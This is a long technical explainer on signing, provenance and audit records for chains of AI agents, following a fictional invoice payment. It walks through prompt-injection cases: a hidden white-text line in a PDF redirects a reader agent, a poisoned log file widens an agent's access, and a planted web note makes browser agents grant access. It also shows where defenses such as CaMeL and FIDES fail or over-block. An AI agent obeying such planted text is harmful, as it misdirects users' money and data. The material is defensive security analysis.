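The March paper recommended that agents verify an HDP token before acting, but the October draft forbids services from using one in any access decision. The bank may not approve a payment because the token is valid, or refuse a payment because the token is missing. Alan Karp, who reviewed the draft, had pointed out that using tokens this way would create a second access control system next to the bank's own, a well-known hazard because it gives attackers another target.

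The change makes sense for a payment like Alice's. Her limit is in a free-text sentence, which a bank can't reliably enforce, and an agent can't narrow the scope for the next agent. Dalugoda announced an HDP integration for CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, while the integration was awaiting review. Someone on the forum raised the point that evidence of a person's approval is different from evidence of its terms. In the commenter's payment example, those terms were the amount, the merchant, the time window and the agent's identity. HDP has no dedicated fields for the amount or merchant. As of the October draft, HDP's reference software still performed the access checks that the draft had removed.

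An auditor can compare Alice's request with each agent's summary to find where the task changed. Dalugoda sketches a way to put this information inside a token that does enforce limits, such as UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), where each delegating agent signs with its own key. The bank would then receive Alice's request, an enforceable limit and evidence of who set it in one token, which seems more useful than a separate HDP token. However, the bank would see only the delegations that led to a request, so a subagent that never contacted the bank would be missing from its records.

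### The cost of verifying offline

According to Dalugoda's paper, a ten-hop HDP token takes under 2 milliseconds to verify and is 4 to 8 kilobytes in size. The paper doesn't describe a test, but the time is plausible, since checking 11 signatures at up to 100 microseconds each takes up to 1.1 milliseconds. The work grows faster than the length of the chain because every signature covers all the earlier hops. Verifying ten hops means processing 55 entries, and verifying 100 means processing 5,050. In Biscuit, each signature covers only its own block, so the work grows in proportion to the number of blocks.

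An issuer can limit the length of an HDP record with max_hops. Under the October draft, agents can still delegate after reaching the limit, but the last recorded agent is responsible for everything that follows, including the actions of any subagents it starts.

Revocation is harder to check offline. *Revocation Statement* (2026), an Internet-Draft from July, proposes signed cancellation notices that anyone can verify offline, but acknowledges that an offline check can't prove that no notice exists. If Alice cancels her orchestrator's permission at 9:30, a service that checks only the signatures will still accept the token at 9:35.

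Short lifetimes reduce the risk, and Birgisson and colleagues suggest that macaroons could last only seconds. But the orchestrator would then have to keep requesting new ones, which brings back the network traffic that macaroons were meant to avoid. A third-party caveat that requires a recent revocation check has the same drawback.

Biscuit uses each block's signature as an identifier for revocation. If the bank revokes Alice's block 1, every token derived from it stops working. If the bank revokes only the orchestrator's block 2, the payment agent loses access, but the orchestrator can make a new token from its earlier copy. HDP no longer supports revocation, because its tokens don't grant access.

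Alice's bank can easily check a list of revoked tokens, because it already has to consult its own database before moving money. It can also record used order numbers there to stop replays. Services spread across many organizations would find this harder, because they would have to share an up-to-date list. An auditor examining last year's payments has less need for such a list, and can verify a Biscuit token or an HDP record with just the issuer's public key, even if the issuer has since shut down.

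## Signed outputs and content rewritten by a language model

An HDP record contains each agent's description of what it did, but nothing links that description to the text the agent sent. If Alice disputes her payment, an investigator will need the texts themselves, including the reader agent's summary and the invoice it summarizes. Signed digests can show which texts the agents exchanged, but not whether the summary describes the invoice accurately.

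### The runtime's signature

Liu and Yu's design, published in August 2026, is meant for investigators who need to know which company released a particular text and whether the company that supposedly asked for it had agreed to the delegation. They call the company that hosts an agent its deployer. Suppose agents.example runs Alice's orchestrator and payment agent, and another company, reader.example, runs the reader.

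The reader agent runs inside an ordinary program, the runtime, which also delivers its output. Before the summary leaves reader.example, the runtime signs a record like this, simplified here:

```json
{
  "deployer": "reader.example",
  "instance": "reader-17",
  "parent": "orchestrator-3",
  "ancestry_depth": 2,
  "output_hash": "e05b22...",
  "binding_scope": "per_turn",
  "nonce": "b81c40...",
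  "expires": "2026-12-11T10:30:00Z"
}
```

The agent doesn't hold the key or fill in any of these fields, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't make it sign the digest of a summary it never sent. The runtime computes the digest from whatever the agent wrote. A hijacked agent can still write a false summary, but the record identifies the exact summary that reader.example released.

An attacker who takes over the runtime can sign anything. Verifiers can't detect the takeover from the signature, so they need other evidence, such as remote attestation of the software the machine is running.

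The binding_scope label specifies how much text a record covers, which may be a session, a turn, a tool call or a fixed number of tokens. Liu and Yu's prototype signs the label but doesn't number sessions or segments, so if an agent streams a long answer in segments, a verifier can't tell whether someone has reordered them or taken one from another session.

### Two companies approve each delegation

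The reader's record names orchestrator-3 as its parent, meaning the agent that gave it the work. To prove that agents.example agrees, both companies sign the same statement. Write V_parent for the orchestrator's record and V_child for the reader's record without its list of approval signatures:

τ = canonical(tag, SHA-256(V_parent), V_child)

approvals = Sign(sk_agents, τ), Sign(sk_reader, τ)

The tag identifies the protocol, so that nobody can present the signatures as part of another protocol. The reader's runtime then signs the completed record, including both approvals.

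Suppose a thief steals reader.example's key and wants to claim that Alice's orchestrator hired the thief's agent. Liu and Yu compare their design with a signed list and a hash tree. In those two alternatives, only the child agent's deployer signs the link. The orchestrator's record isn't secret, so the thief can compute its digest, sign the link with the stolen key and pass every check. Liu and Yu's design also requires approval from agents.example, which never signed the link, so the claim fails.

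The protection applies only between companies. Because agents.example runs both the orchestrator and the payment agent, it alone signs the delegation between them and could later rewrite that part of the history.

The parent's approval also comes late. V_child contains the digest of the summary, so agents.example can sign only after the reader has done its work. If agents.example refuses or doesn't answer, the delegation fails. The failure comes in time to reject a summary, but it can't undo a transfer that an agent has already ordered through a tool.

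An investigator who has the summary and the records checks them together:

1. Look up the deployer's public key in a local registry and confirm that nobody has revoked it.
2. Verify the runtime's signature, the expiry time and the nonce.
3. Compute the digest of the summary and compare it with output_hash.
4. Check each record's link to its parent, and both approvals wherever the work passed between companies.
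5. Count the records and compare the number with ancestry_depth, which exposes a chain that someone has cut short.

Altered text fails even if the chain of delegations is perfect, and a forged delegation fails even if the text is intact.

A verifier revokes a stolen key by marking it as revoked in its own registry. The prototype has no way to notify other verifiers or replace the key. As written, the checks would also reject a genuine record if someone examined it after it expired or after its key was revoked. An investigator looking into last month's payment would have to apply the checks as of the payment date.

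### Tests of the attestations

Liu and Yu generated 27,000 invalid chains, for example by removing a record from the middle, moving a record from one chain to another or changing a record after other records had referred to it. The verifier rejected all of them. They acknowledge that this tests their program on attacks they specified themselves, and doesn't measure how secure the design is.

They also ran a live workflow on one computer. A parent agent found a child agent through A2A (Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents to call one another). The child then called an MCP tool, and a local Llama 3.1 model wrote the answer. Each version ran 30 tasks:

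| Who signs the delegation | Mean time per task | Size of the evidence | False claim made with the child's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 770.8 ms | None | Nothing to check |
| The child's deployer | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Both deployers | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

The version with one signature took longer than the version with two, even though it does less work, so the differences in time are probably mostly noise. The model took 681 milliseconds on average to write its answer, far more time than the signatures added.

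The verifier accepted all 1,000 valid chains in tests on three Amazon cloud servers in separate zones. Creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0, with no language model or encrypted connection involved. The verifier rejected replayed records, an unregistered parent and a revoked key. But Liu and Yu controlled both sides of every delegation, so the tests don't show how the approvals would work between companies with separate staff, networks and interests.

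### Digests before and after each step

The attestation identifies the summary that reader.example released, but not the invoice that the reader worked from. Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance*, propose a log that covers both. Their Internet-Draft dates from March and was set to expire on September 19. The reader's entry might be:

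```json
{
  "type": "non_deterministic",
  "sub": "spiffe://reader.example/reader",
  "input_hash": "sha256:9c41d7...",
  "output_hash": "sha256:e05b22...",
  "iat": 1796981350,
  "intent_digest": "sha256:40b6fa...",
  "intent_sig": "..."
}
```

The agent signs the intent_digest, which covers the entry's other fields. "Non-deterministic" means nobody can reproduce the output by repeating the step. A program that follows a fixed rule, such as rejecting amounts over a limit, writes a "deterministic" entry with a digest of the rule. An auditor who has the input can apply the rule again and compare the results.

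Each log entry's output digest must equal the next entry's input digest, so a mismatch exposes an unrecorded change, as with in-toto's MATCH rules. If reader.example claims that another company altered its summary, the investigator can use the log to check whether reader.example's key signed the digest of the disputed text.

The log stays outside the token. The authorization server combines the entries' digests in pairs, repeats this with the results until one digest remains, and puts that digest in the token. The digest takes up about 64 bytes however long the log is. The bank normally checks only that the digest is there, since it doesn't have the texts. For transfers and other risky requests, Krishnan and colleagues recommend verifying the whole log.

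Alice's payment doesn't fit this format well, because each entry has one input digest and the orchestrator combines her instruction with the reader's summary. If the orchestrator records a digest of both together, that digest matches neither source, and an auditor would see a broken link even though nothing went wrong.

Under the draft, auditors also check that the writer of each non-deterministic entry appears in the token's list of delegations. The draft's example fails this check because its log includes an AI safety filter that isn't in the list. Alice's reader would fail it too, since the reader never receives authority to pay.

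A digest meant to hide a short text can still reveal it. Someone who knows that a summary consists of an amount and an account number can compute digests for likely combinations until one matches. Krishnan and colleagues suggest adding random data to the text before hashing it.

Each agent signs its own entries, so a hijacked reader with access to its key could record the digest of a different invoice. It would be better to combine the two designs and have the runtime sign both digests. Even then, the entry would prove only that one text went in and another came out. If the reader misreads a digit, the summary still comes from the invoice, but the invoice doesn't support it. Wang and colleagues call this an attributable hallucination. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in their survey tests the complete chain of provenance.

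### An invoice with a hidden instruction

Suppose a thief intercepts the supplier's email and adds a line to the PDF in white text on a white background, telling automated readers to report the thief's account number. The visible account number is still the supplier's. The reader obeys the hidden line, and the log, leaving out Alice's instruction, contains:

```text
reader         in   9c41d7   the PDF, with the hidden line
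               out  e05b22   "480 EUR to THIEF-ACCOUNT"
orchestrator   in   e05b22
               out  7af310   "Invoice 2217: pay 480 EUR to THIEF-ACCOUNT"
payment agent  in   7af310
               out  c2d984   the order to the bank
```

Every check passes:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Did each agent's key sign its entry? | Yes |
| Does each input match the previous output? | Yes |
| Did agents.example approve the reader's work? | Yes |
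| Does the token name Alice and the payment agent? | Yes |
| Is 480 within Alice's limit? | Yes |

An investigator who obtains the PDF can compute its digest, find that it matches 9c41d7, and see that the visible account number differs from the one in the summary. These checks show that the fault occurred at the reader and that the PDF already contained the hidden line when the reader opened it, but they happen after the money has gone.

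If the thief instead replaced the visible account number and added a false notice of new bank details, the summary would match the PDF, and only the supplier could tell the investigator that the notice was false.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) defines an agent as hijacked when content it encounters causes it to act outside its task, even though the user's account permits each action. In its example, a user asks an agent to find out why a computing job failed, and a poisoned log file leads the agent to read a different project's files. The user has access to both projects, so the system may record nothing unusual. The agent has exceeded the limits implied by its task, but ordinary access controls don't record those limits.

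Narrower permissions help when the task needs less access than the account has. In a case from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks an orchestrator only to summarize invoices. Text in one message requests a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The payment tool then receives a valid credential. A Biscuit token restricted to reading would have stopped that payment. The same restriction would not work for Alice, because she did ask for a payment.

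The service can also compare a request with details the user named beforehand. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) planted a two-sentence note on web pages that led browser agents to grant an outsider access to the user's account. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs. Hossen then gave the service a short list, fixed before the agent started, of what the user's task had named, such as the application and the account. The agents still sent the request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected every one. It accepted the request in every control run where the task had named it.

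This is strong evidence for checking at the service, where a hijacked agent can't interfere. Such a check wouldn't protect Alice's payment, though, because she named only the invoice, not the supplier's account.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Several systems instead track each value's source while the agent works. They would mark the account number as coming from an emailed PDF, and a program could use that mark to block the payment.

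Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, appeared in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it splits the work between two language models. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted documents but can't call tools. For Alice's request, the plan might be:

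```python
invoice = read_file("invoice-2217.pdf")
details = query_ai_assistant(f"Find the amount and account: {invoice}", Payment)
send_money(recipient=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. The privileged model never reads the PDF, so the hidden line can't add a step, such as emailing Alice's bank statements to the thief, but it can still change the value of details.account.

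The interpreter gives every value two labels, one listing its sources and one listing who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their sources. Before each tool call, a short program checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before anything runs. It assigns each value one of four levels:

trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model

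A value computed from several others takes the highest level among them. One of their example rules covers payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and "tainted" covers the top two levels. Alice's plan breaks the rule because both the account and the amount come from the quarantined model. CaMeLoT would therefore refuse the thief's payment without opening the invoice, but it would also refuse to pay an honest invoice, because it checks only where these values came from.

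This strictness reduces the number of tasks completed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work, and that splitting the work roughly doubles the number of model calls. In 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49 of them. In banking it completed 6 of 16, and both CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked another 6. Across the 97 tasks, both systems allowed 22 plans that didn't do what the user wanted, so the security rules didn't cause every failure.

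Tallam and Miller also point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect what the agent finally tells the user. If a document tells its reader to forward it to an outside address, the agent's summary may repeat that instruction to the user, who might follow it.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text in variables

CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what a document contains. FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model look at untrusted text when it has to, at the price of losing permissions afterwards. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything derived from both is untrusted:

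T ⊔ U = U

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model extract information from it. If the planner reads the variable's contents, its whole conversation becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks consequential actions from then on.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. After correcting the benchmark's scoring by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its rules and none with them. The rules reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

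| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Results on the banking tasks were poor partly because many of them involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the rules forbid. A stronger model helped in some areas. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

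The result of zero attacks doesn't cover Alice's invoice. The rules in the test checked only whether the planner had chosen the action in a trusted conversation, not the action's details. FIDES would decide to pay because Alice asked it to, then pass the thief's account number from a variable to the transfer tool without breaking a rule. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate the isolated model, for instance into returning an empty summary. They suggest also requiring the action's details to be trusted, but this would block honest invoices too, as in CaMeLoT.

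A less drastic solution in FIDES is to force the isolated model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no or a choice from a list, so that a malicious document has little influence. If Alice keeps a list of her suppliers' accounts, the model could pick one of them instead of copying a number from the PDF. At worst, the hidden line could then cause the money to go to the wrong supplier, but Alice would have to add each new supplier herself.

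### Asking Alice less often

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons make tracking look more expensive than it is. An ordinary agent completes more tasks only if it may act without asking, and in practice many products make users approve every consequential action. Counting only AgentDojo tasks completed without human approval, they found with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

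| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent, asking only when a label breaks a rule | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES, gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can avoid breaking the rules. With the o4-mini model and the option to ask for approval, it completed about as many tasks as FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but asked roughly half as often. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without asking for approval. Those tasks were easy to protect, however, because the agent only had to comment or vote on a post and never needed to read the untrusted text.

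PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. Endorsing Alice's PDF invoice would be a mistake, since that would also endorse the white text she can't see. It would be safer to show her the amount, the account number and where each came from, and ask her to approve the payment.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) leaves the planner unchanged and checks each tool call just before it runs. It turns the user's authenticated request into limits on purpose, resources and budget, and compares the call's effects with those limits. It also traces whether protected data, such as a password, could have reached the call. On eight benchmarks with three families of models, PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced the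 share of tasks completed by at most three percentage points.

That is a much smaller loss than FIDES's, though the benchmarks and models differ. Most of the gain in security came from comparing effects with the request, and relatively little from tracing data. The version that Li and colleagues tested can restore a call that the tracing check blocked, so their formal guarantee doesn't fully apply to it. A search for new attacks failed in all 30 attempts to make an agent exceed the user's request. But the thief's payment might not exceed Alice's request, since she never named the account.

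Tracing data through a language model remains the weak point. PACE looks for exact copies of protected values and some re-encodings of them, but misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces. In *Kairos* (2026), another October design, a monitor records what the agent reads and then checks whether the agent could have legitimately obtained the values in each action, without tracing them through the model. This works well for an account number, which has to be copied exactly. It doesn't work well for a judgment such as "this supplier is reliable", because the output may not repeat any phrase from the text that led to it.

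*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan, including alternatives for different situations, before another model looks at the screen. A separate check stops the run if it detects an attack on what that model reports.

### When the account number leaves the system

The labels in these systems exist in the software that runs the agent, and the bank receives only an amount and an account number.

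A label that marks content as untrusted can be lost when one agent passes the content to another. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) tested a case in which one agent reads an untrusted instruction and sends it to a second agent. When the message went through the tracking software, the label stayed with it, and the software blocked the second agent's action. If the first agent paraphrases the instruction and sends it by another route, the label is lost, and signing the message doesn't restore it. *SafeFlow* (2026) also copies labels from message to message, and doesn't let a model remove a label by explaining that the content is harmless.

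Saved notes cause a similar problem. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. If the orchestrator saves the supplier's details on Monday and pays on Friday, the thief's account number could come back from memory as trusted data. MemLineage stores the label with the saved entry. Kairos attaches to anything an agent writes the combined labels of everything the agent had already read. This is safe, but it soon marks almost everything as untrusted.

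Labels can cross between companies if somebody signs them. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes attaching a message's verified source to its content as a label, which the receiving agent then carries into its memory and its later results. For Alice's payment, the runtime at agents.example could sign a statement like this and send it with the order:

```json
{
  "order_hash": "c2d984...",
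  "amount_eur": {"value": 480, "source": "invoice-2217.pdf", "trusted": false},
  "to_account": {"value": "THIEF-ACCOUNT", "source": "invoice-2217.pdf", "trusted": false},
  "limit_eur": {"value": 500, "source": "alice", "trusted": true}
}
```

The bank could then ask Alice to confirm the account number before paying, which the signatures in the log would have given it no reason to do. But the bank would have to trust agents.example to have labeled the account number correctly, much as a mail server trusts the results in an ARC record.

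Banks can't expect such labels soon. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a May 2026 survey, found eight academic designs that label data or agents by how much to trust them, but no production system that does.

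## The proposed IETF architecture for auditing agents

If agents.example labels the account number as untrusted, the bank has to rely on that company's claim that the label is correct. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, each agent and each service keep separate records of the same task so that an auditor can compare them.

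Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German security research institute, proposed the architecture in an Internet-Draft, which is an individual submission. Version 01 is dated September 7, 2026, and expires on March 11, 2027. It describes roles and lists standards that still need to be written, and its field names are placeholders.

In one of the proposal's examples, a traveler asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. The traveler's agent had passed the request to a booking agency's agent, which passed it to an airline's agent. To claim a refund, the traveler has to find out which of the three agents went wrong.

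### Separate records with a shared context

For Alice's payment, her app would record the instruction, the agents would record their decisions and delegations, and the bank would record each request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported sending.

The records are kept in an audit store, which should be separate from the agent because an agent's records of itself can't settle a dispute with an outsider. The September version also allows each agent to run its own store and send copies to the store of the agent it is dealing with. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this places more trust in each operator, but a copy at another company would expose later edits to the original.

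The records need shared identifiers so that an auditor can match them. These could travel in the headers of a web request:

```text
Audit-Trace-ID: alice-2217
Audit-Parent-ID: act-1
Audit-Actor: payment-agent
Audit-On-Behalf-Of: alice
Audit-Delegation-Chain: alice, orchestrator, payment-agent
```

The trace identifier stays the same for the whole task, and the parent identifier identifies the previous event. A dishonest payment agent could send another task's trace identifier, and the bank would record the payment under that task. Putting the identifiers in a signed access token would prevent the agent from changing them.

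However, the draft's example of such a token needs correcting. According to the text, a human user is the subject of every token issued for the task, but the example names the agent as the subject and lists the user only in the audit field. A bank that followed the token exchange standard would conclude that the agent was acting for itself.

### The four record types

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), the first version of the draft, introduced four types of record in May:

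- **Interaction records** hold prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents.
- **Action records** describe calls to tools and services at the point where they took effect.
- **Delegation records** show who gave authority to whom, with its scope and constraints.
- **Authorization transition records** show each change in what an agent may do, such as a new approval, a narrower limit or a revocation.

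The September version keeps all four. It adds the flight example and the option for agents to store each other's records, and drops "AI" from the title because the design would suit other automated work too. It also limits the architecture to investigating actions after they happen, and does not cover using the records to block an action in progress.

The authorization transitions let an auditor work out what Alice allowed at any moment. Write A(t) for the permission in force at time t:

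A(t) = the new state in the latest transition record dated t or earlier

Suppose Alice lowers her limit from 500 euros to 400 at 09:29:30, and the payment agent orders a transfer of 480 at 09:30:03. Her limit at that moment, A(09:30:03), is 400, so the order exceeded it even if the agent's token still allowed 500. This conclusion depends on accurate clocks. If Alice's phone runs a minute slow, she actually lowered the limit at 09:30:30, after the agent ordered the transfer.

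### Reconstructing the payment

If Alice leaves her limit at 500, the records of an honest payment might look like this:

| Time | Record | Writer | Content | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:28:10 | int-1, interaction | Alice's app | "Pay invoice 2217, up to 500 euros" | None |
| 09:28:12 | auth-1, authorization transition | Authorization server | Payments up to 500 euros now allowed | int-1 |
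| 09:28:20 | del-1, delegation | Orchestrator | The reader may open the invoice | int-1 |
| 09:29:10 | int-2, interaction | Reader | "480 EUR to SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT" | del-1 |
| 09:29:50 | del-2, delegation | Orchestrator | The payment agent may send 480 euros to SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT | int-2 |
| 09:30:03 | act-1, action | Payment agent | Ordered the transfer | del-2 |
| 09:30:04 | act-2, action | Bank | Carried out the transfer | act-1 |

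An auditor can start with the bank's record and follow the parent records back through the payment agent's order, the orchestrator's delegation and the reader's summary to Alice's request. Unlike an ordinary delegation token, the records include the reader, because they also cover messages between agents and permission to read a file.

The payment also depended on Alice's limit in auth-1, but the draft's examples give each record only one parent. The auditor can find auth-1 by its trace identifier, but no link shows that the orchestrator took the limit into account.

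In the draft's format, the bank's record might be:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-2",
  "trace_id": "alice-2217",
  "parent_id": "act-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-11T09:30:04Z",
  "type": "action",
  "recorder": "bank.example",
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "payment-agent"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "alice"},
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "transfers.bank.example",
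    "operation": "transfer",
    "amount_eur": 480,
    "to_account": "SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["alice", "orchestrator", "payment-agent"],
  "authorization": {"scope": ["payments"]}
}
```

The draft's example has no fields for the recorder, the amount or the account, so the example here adds them. The draft is also unclear about who writes action records. In one passage, the agent writes them and services write a "service record", which isn't one of the four record types. In another, the service records the call at its own boundary. The table includes an action record from both the agent and the service because the auditor needs both.

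Kühlewind and Birkholz mention two financial laws, SOX in the US and PSD2 in the EU, as examples of rules that require transactions to be attributable, authorized and auditable. Alice's seven records would also cover what the US banking associations asked NIST about, as long as the records were consistent with one another.

### When the agent's record and the bank's disagree

Suppose 4,800 euros leave Alice's account, and the last two records don't match:

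```text
act-1   payment agent   09:30:03   480 EUR    SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT
act-2   bank            09:30:04   4800 EUR   SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT
```

The reader's summary and the orchestrator's delegation both give 480, so the discrepancy arose between the payment agent and the bank. The agent may have ordered 4,800 and recorded 480, the bank may have processed the order wrongly, or a program between them may have changed it. The two records alone don't show which of these happened.

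If the bank can produce an order for 4,800 euros signed by the payment agent, then either the agent's record is false or someone else used its key. Without a signed order, an auditor has only the conflicting accounts of the bank and agents.example, even if the agent used a key-bound token.

Other combinations point the auditor elsewhere:

| Payment agent's record | Bank's record | What to check next |
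|---|---|---|
| 480 euros to the supplier | None | Whether the supplier received the money, since the order may have been lost or the bank may have failed to record it |
| None | 480 euros to the thief | Whether someone stole the agent's credential, or the agent acted where its recorder couldn't see |
| 480 euros to the thief | 480 euros to the thief | The reader's summary and the invoice, because the last hop worked correctly |

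Matching records are good evidence only if independent parties wrote them. If one company runs the agents, the audit store and the service, it can make all the records match. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with operators who collude across every role.

### Remote attestation of one machine

Even if the signature on the reader's record is valid, a thief's program may have written it with the reader's key. Remote attestation provides evidence, rooted in hardware, of what software a machine is running. The draft uses RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), an IETF architecture published in 2023. For the reader's machine, the process could work like this:

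1. A verifier sends the machine a nonce.
2. The machine has computed digests of its software while loading it. A protected chip signs them together with the nonce, using a key that the software can't copy. RATS calls the result Evidence.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the help of an Endorsement, a statement in which the manufacturer vouches for the chip.
4. The verifier compares the digests with Reference Values, which are the digests of approved software.
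5. The verifier signs an Attestation Result, and the reader's record includes it or refers to it.

If a thief has replaced the reader's runtime, the digests won't match in step 4. But a reader hijacked by the hidden line in the invoice will pass, because the line changes the model's input but not the software. Approved software with a security flaw will also pass. If reader.example rents its language model from another company, the evidence covers the program that calls the model but not the model itself.

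### Why attested machines don't add up to an attested chain

Even if the machines running the reader, the orchestrator and the payment agent all pass attestation, the auditor has no proof that the summary the orchestrator used came from the attested reader. A thief could also forward the verifier's nonce to a genuine reader machine and present the reply as evidence about the thief's own machine.

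To connect the machines, the evidence would have to cover the key that each one uses to sign its records, and the records would have to cover the texts. Write Eₙ for the nth machine's evidence and Rₙ for its record:

Eₙ = Sign(chipₙ, softwareₙ, pkₙ, nonceₙ)

Rₙ = Sign(skₙ, digest(inputₙ), digest(outputₙ))

digest(outputₙ) = digest(inputₙ₊₁)

If skₙ never leaves the genuine machine, the thief can't sign records with it, so forwarding a reply no longer works. The last equation links the texts the same way Krishnan and colleagues' log does, but an orchestrator with several inputs would have to list a digest for each input.

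This is difficult to arrange across companies. The auditor needs a current list of approved software from every operator, and each list changes whenever the software is updated. The machines may have different makers, and the auditor has to trust each maker's chips. Evidence collected in the morning may be out of date by the time an agent pays in the afternoon. If the summary passes through a currency converter with no attestation, evidence from the machines on either side can't show what the converter did.

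Kühlewind and Birkholz leave a future specification to define how a record refers to its evidence, and their draft has no rule for combining results from several machines. A record can note that no evidence is available. Even a complete chain of evidence would show only which programs handled which texts.

### Transparency logs and receipts

Attestation doesn't stop a company from rewriting its records after a complaint. Suppose agents.example learns of Alice's dispute, replaces the orchestrator's delegation record with one that favors the company, and signs the replacement. The new signature verifies, so if the company controls the only copy, nobody else can tell that the record was changed.

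An append-only transparency log makes this kind of change detectable. The draft uses SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF design for such logs. The writer of a record signs it and submits it to the log, which returns a receipt tying the record to its position there.

A log can produce compact receipts by arranging digests in a tree. With four of Alice's records, the tree would be:

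```text
a = SHA-256(int-2)      b = SHA-256(del-2)
c = SHA-256(act-1)      d = SHA-256(act-2)

e = SHA-256(a, b)       f = SHA-256(c, d)

root = SHA-256(e, f)
```

The receipt for the orchestrator's delegation, del-2, contains the delegation's position in the log, the digests a and f, and the log's signature on the root. An auditor computes the digest b from the record, combines it with a to get e, and combines e with f to get the root. If agents.example has changed the record, the result won't match the signed root. A log with a million entries needs only 20 digests per receipt, or 640 bytes.

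The receipt proves that the record existed in this form when the log accepted it, but the record could have been false from the start. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows. If that system is offline for an hour, its operator can change the unregistered records during that time.

The log's operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to Alice and the other to the bank. Each receipt would verify against its own root, so Alice and the bank would notice only if they compared roots. According to one passage in the draft, a log rules out such inconsistent views. The more cautious advice in the security section is that anyone worried about a compromised log should register records with several logs and check that they agree.

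### An event that nobody recorded

Suppose the hidden line in the PDF also makes the reader send Alice's invoice to the thief's website, by a route that the reader's recorder doesn't monitor. The thief's website won't contribute a record. Every record is genuine, has a receipt and agrees with the others, but none shows the leak.

If someone deleted act-1, the bank's record would still list it as a parent. Nothing refers to the leak, so evidence of it would have to come from outside the agents, such as from reader.example's network equipment. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture can't make a hostile service record what happened, or show that the model behind an agent has the right goals.

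### What linked records reveal about Alice

Agents' records can reveal a person's purposes as well as their actions. Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing what they told their agent. They might have asked for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Nobody selling the ticket necessarily needs all of those details, but someone who could link the records might piece them together.

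Flanagan points out that an agent can compare prices and buy something without its user seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade, which threatens some companies' business models. Those companies may want access to records made for auditors, which could help them recover some of what they used to learn from a customer's browsing.

Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that the danger is real. Even without any text, the shared identifiers show other companies that a task exists, roughly how large it is, which agents took part earlier and how the steps fit together. Operators already use similar traces from ordinary software to profile accounts, and attackers use them to study their targets. The draft suggests several protections, each of which makes an investigation harder:

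| What the records reveal | Suggested protection | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| The text of Alice's request | Register only a digest and keep the text elsewhere | The digest is of little use if the text is lost |
| The results of tool calls | Use a digest, or encrypt the results for a chosen auditor | Other investigators can't read them |
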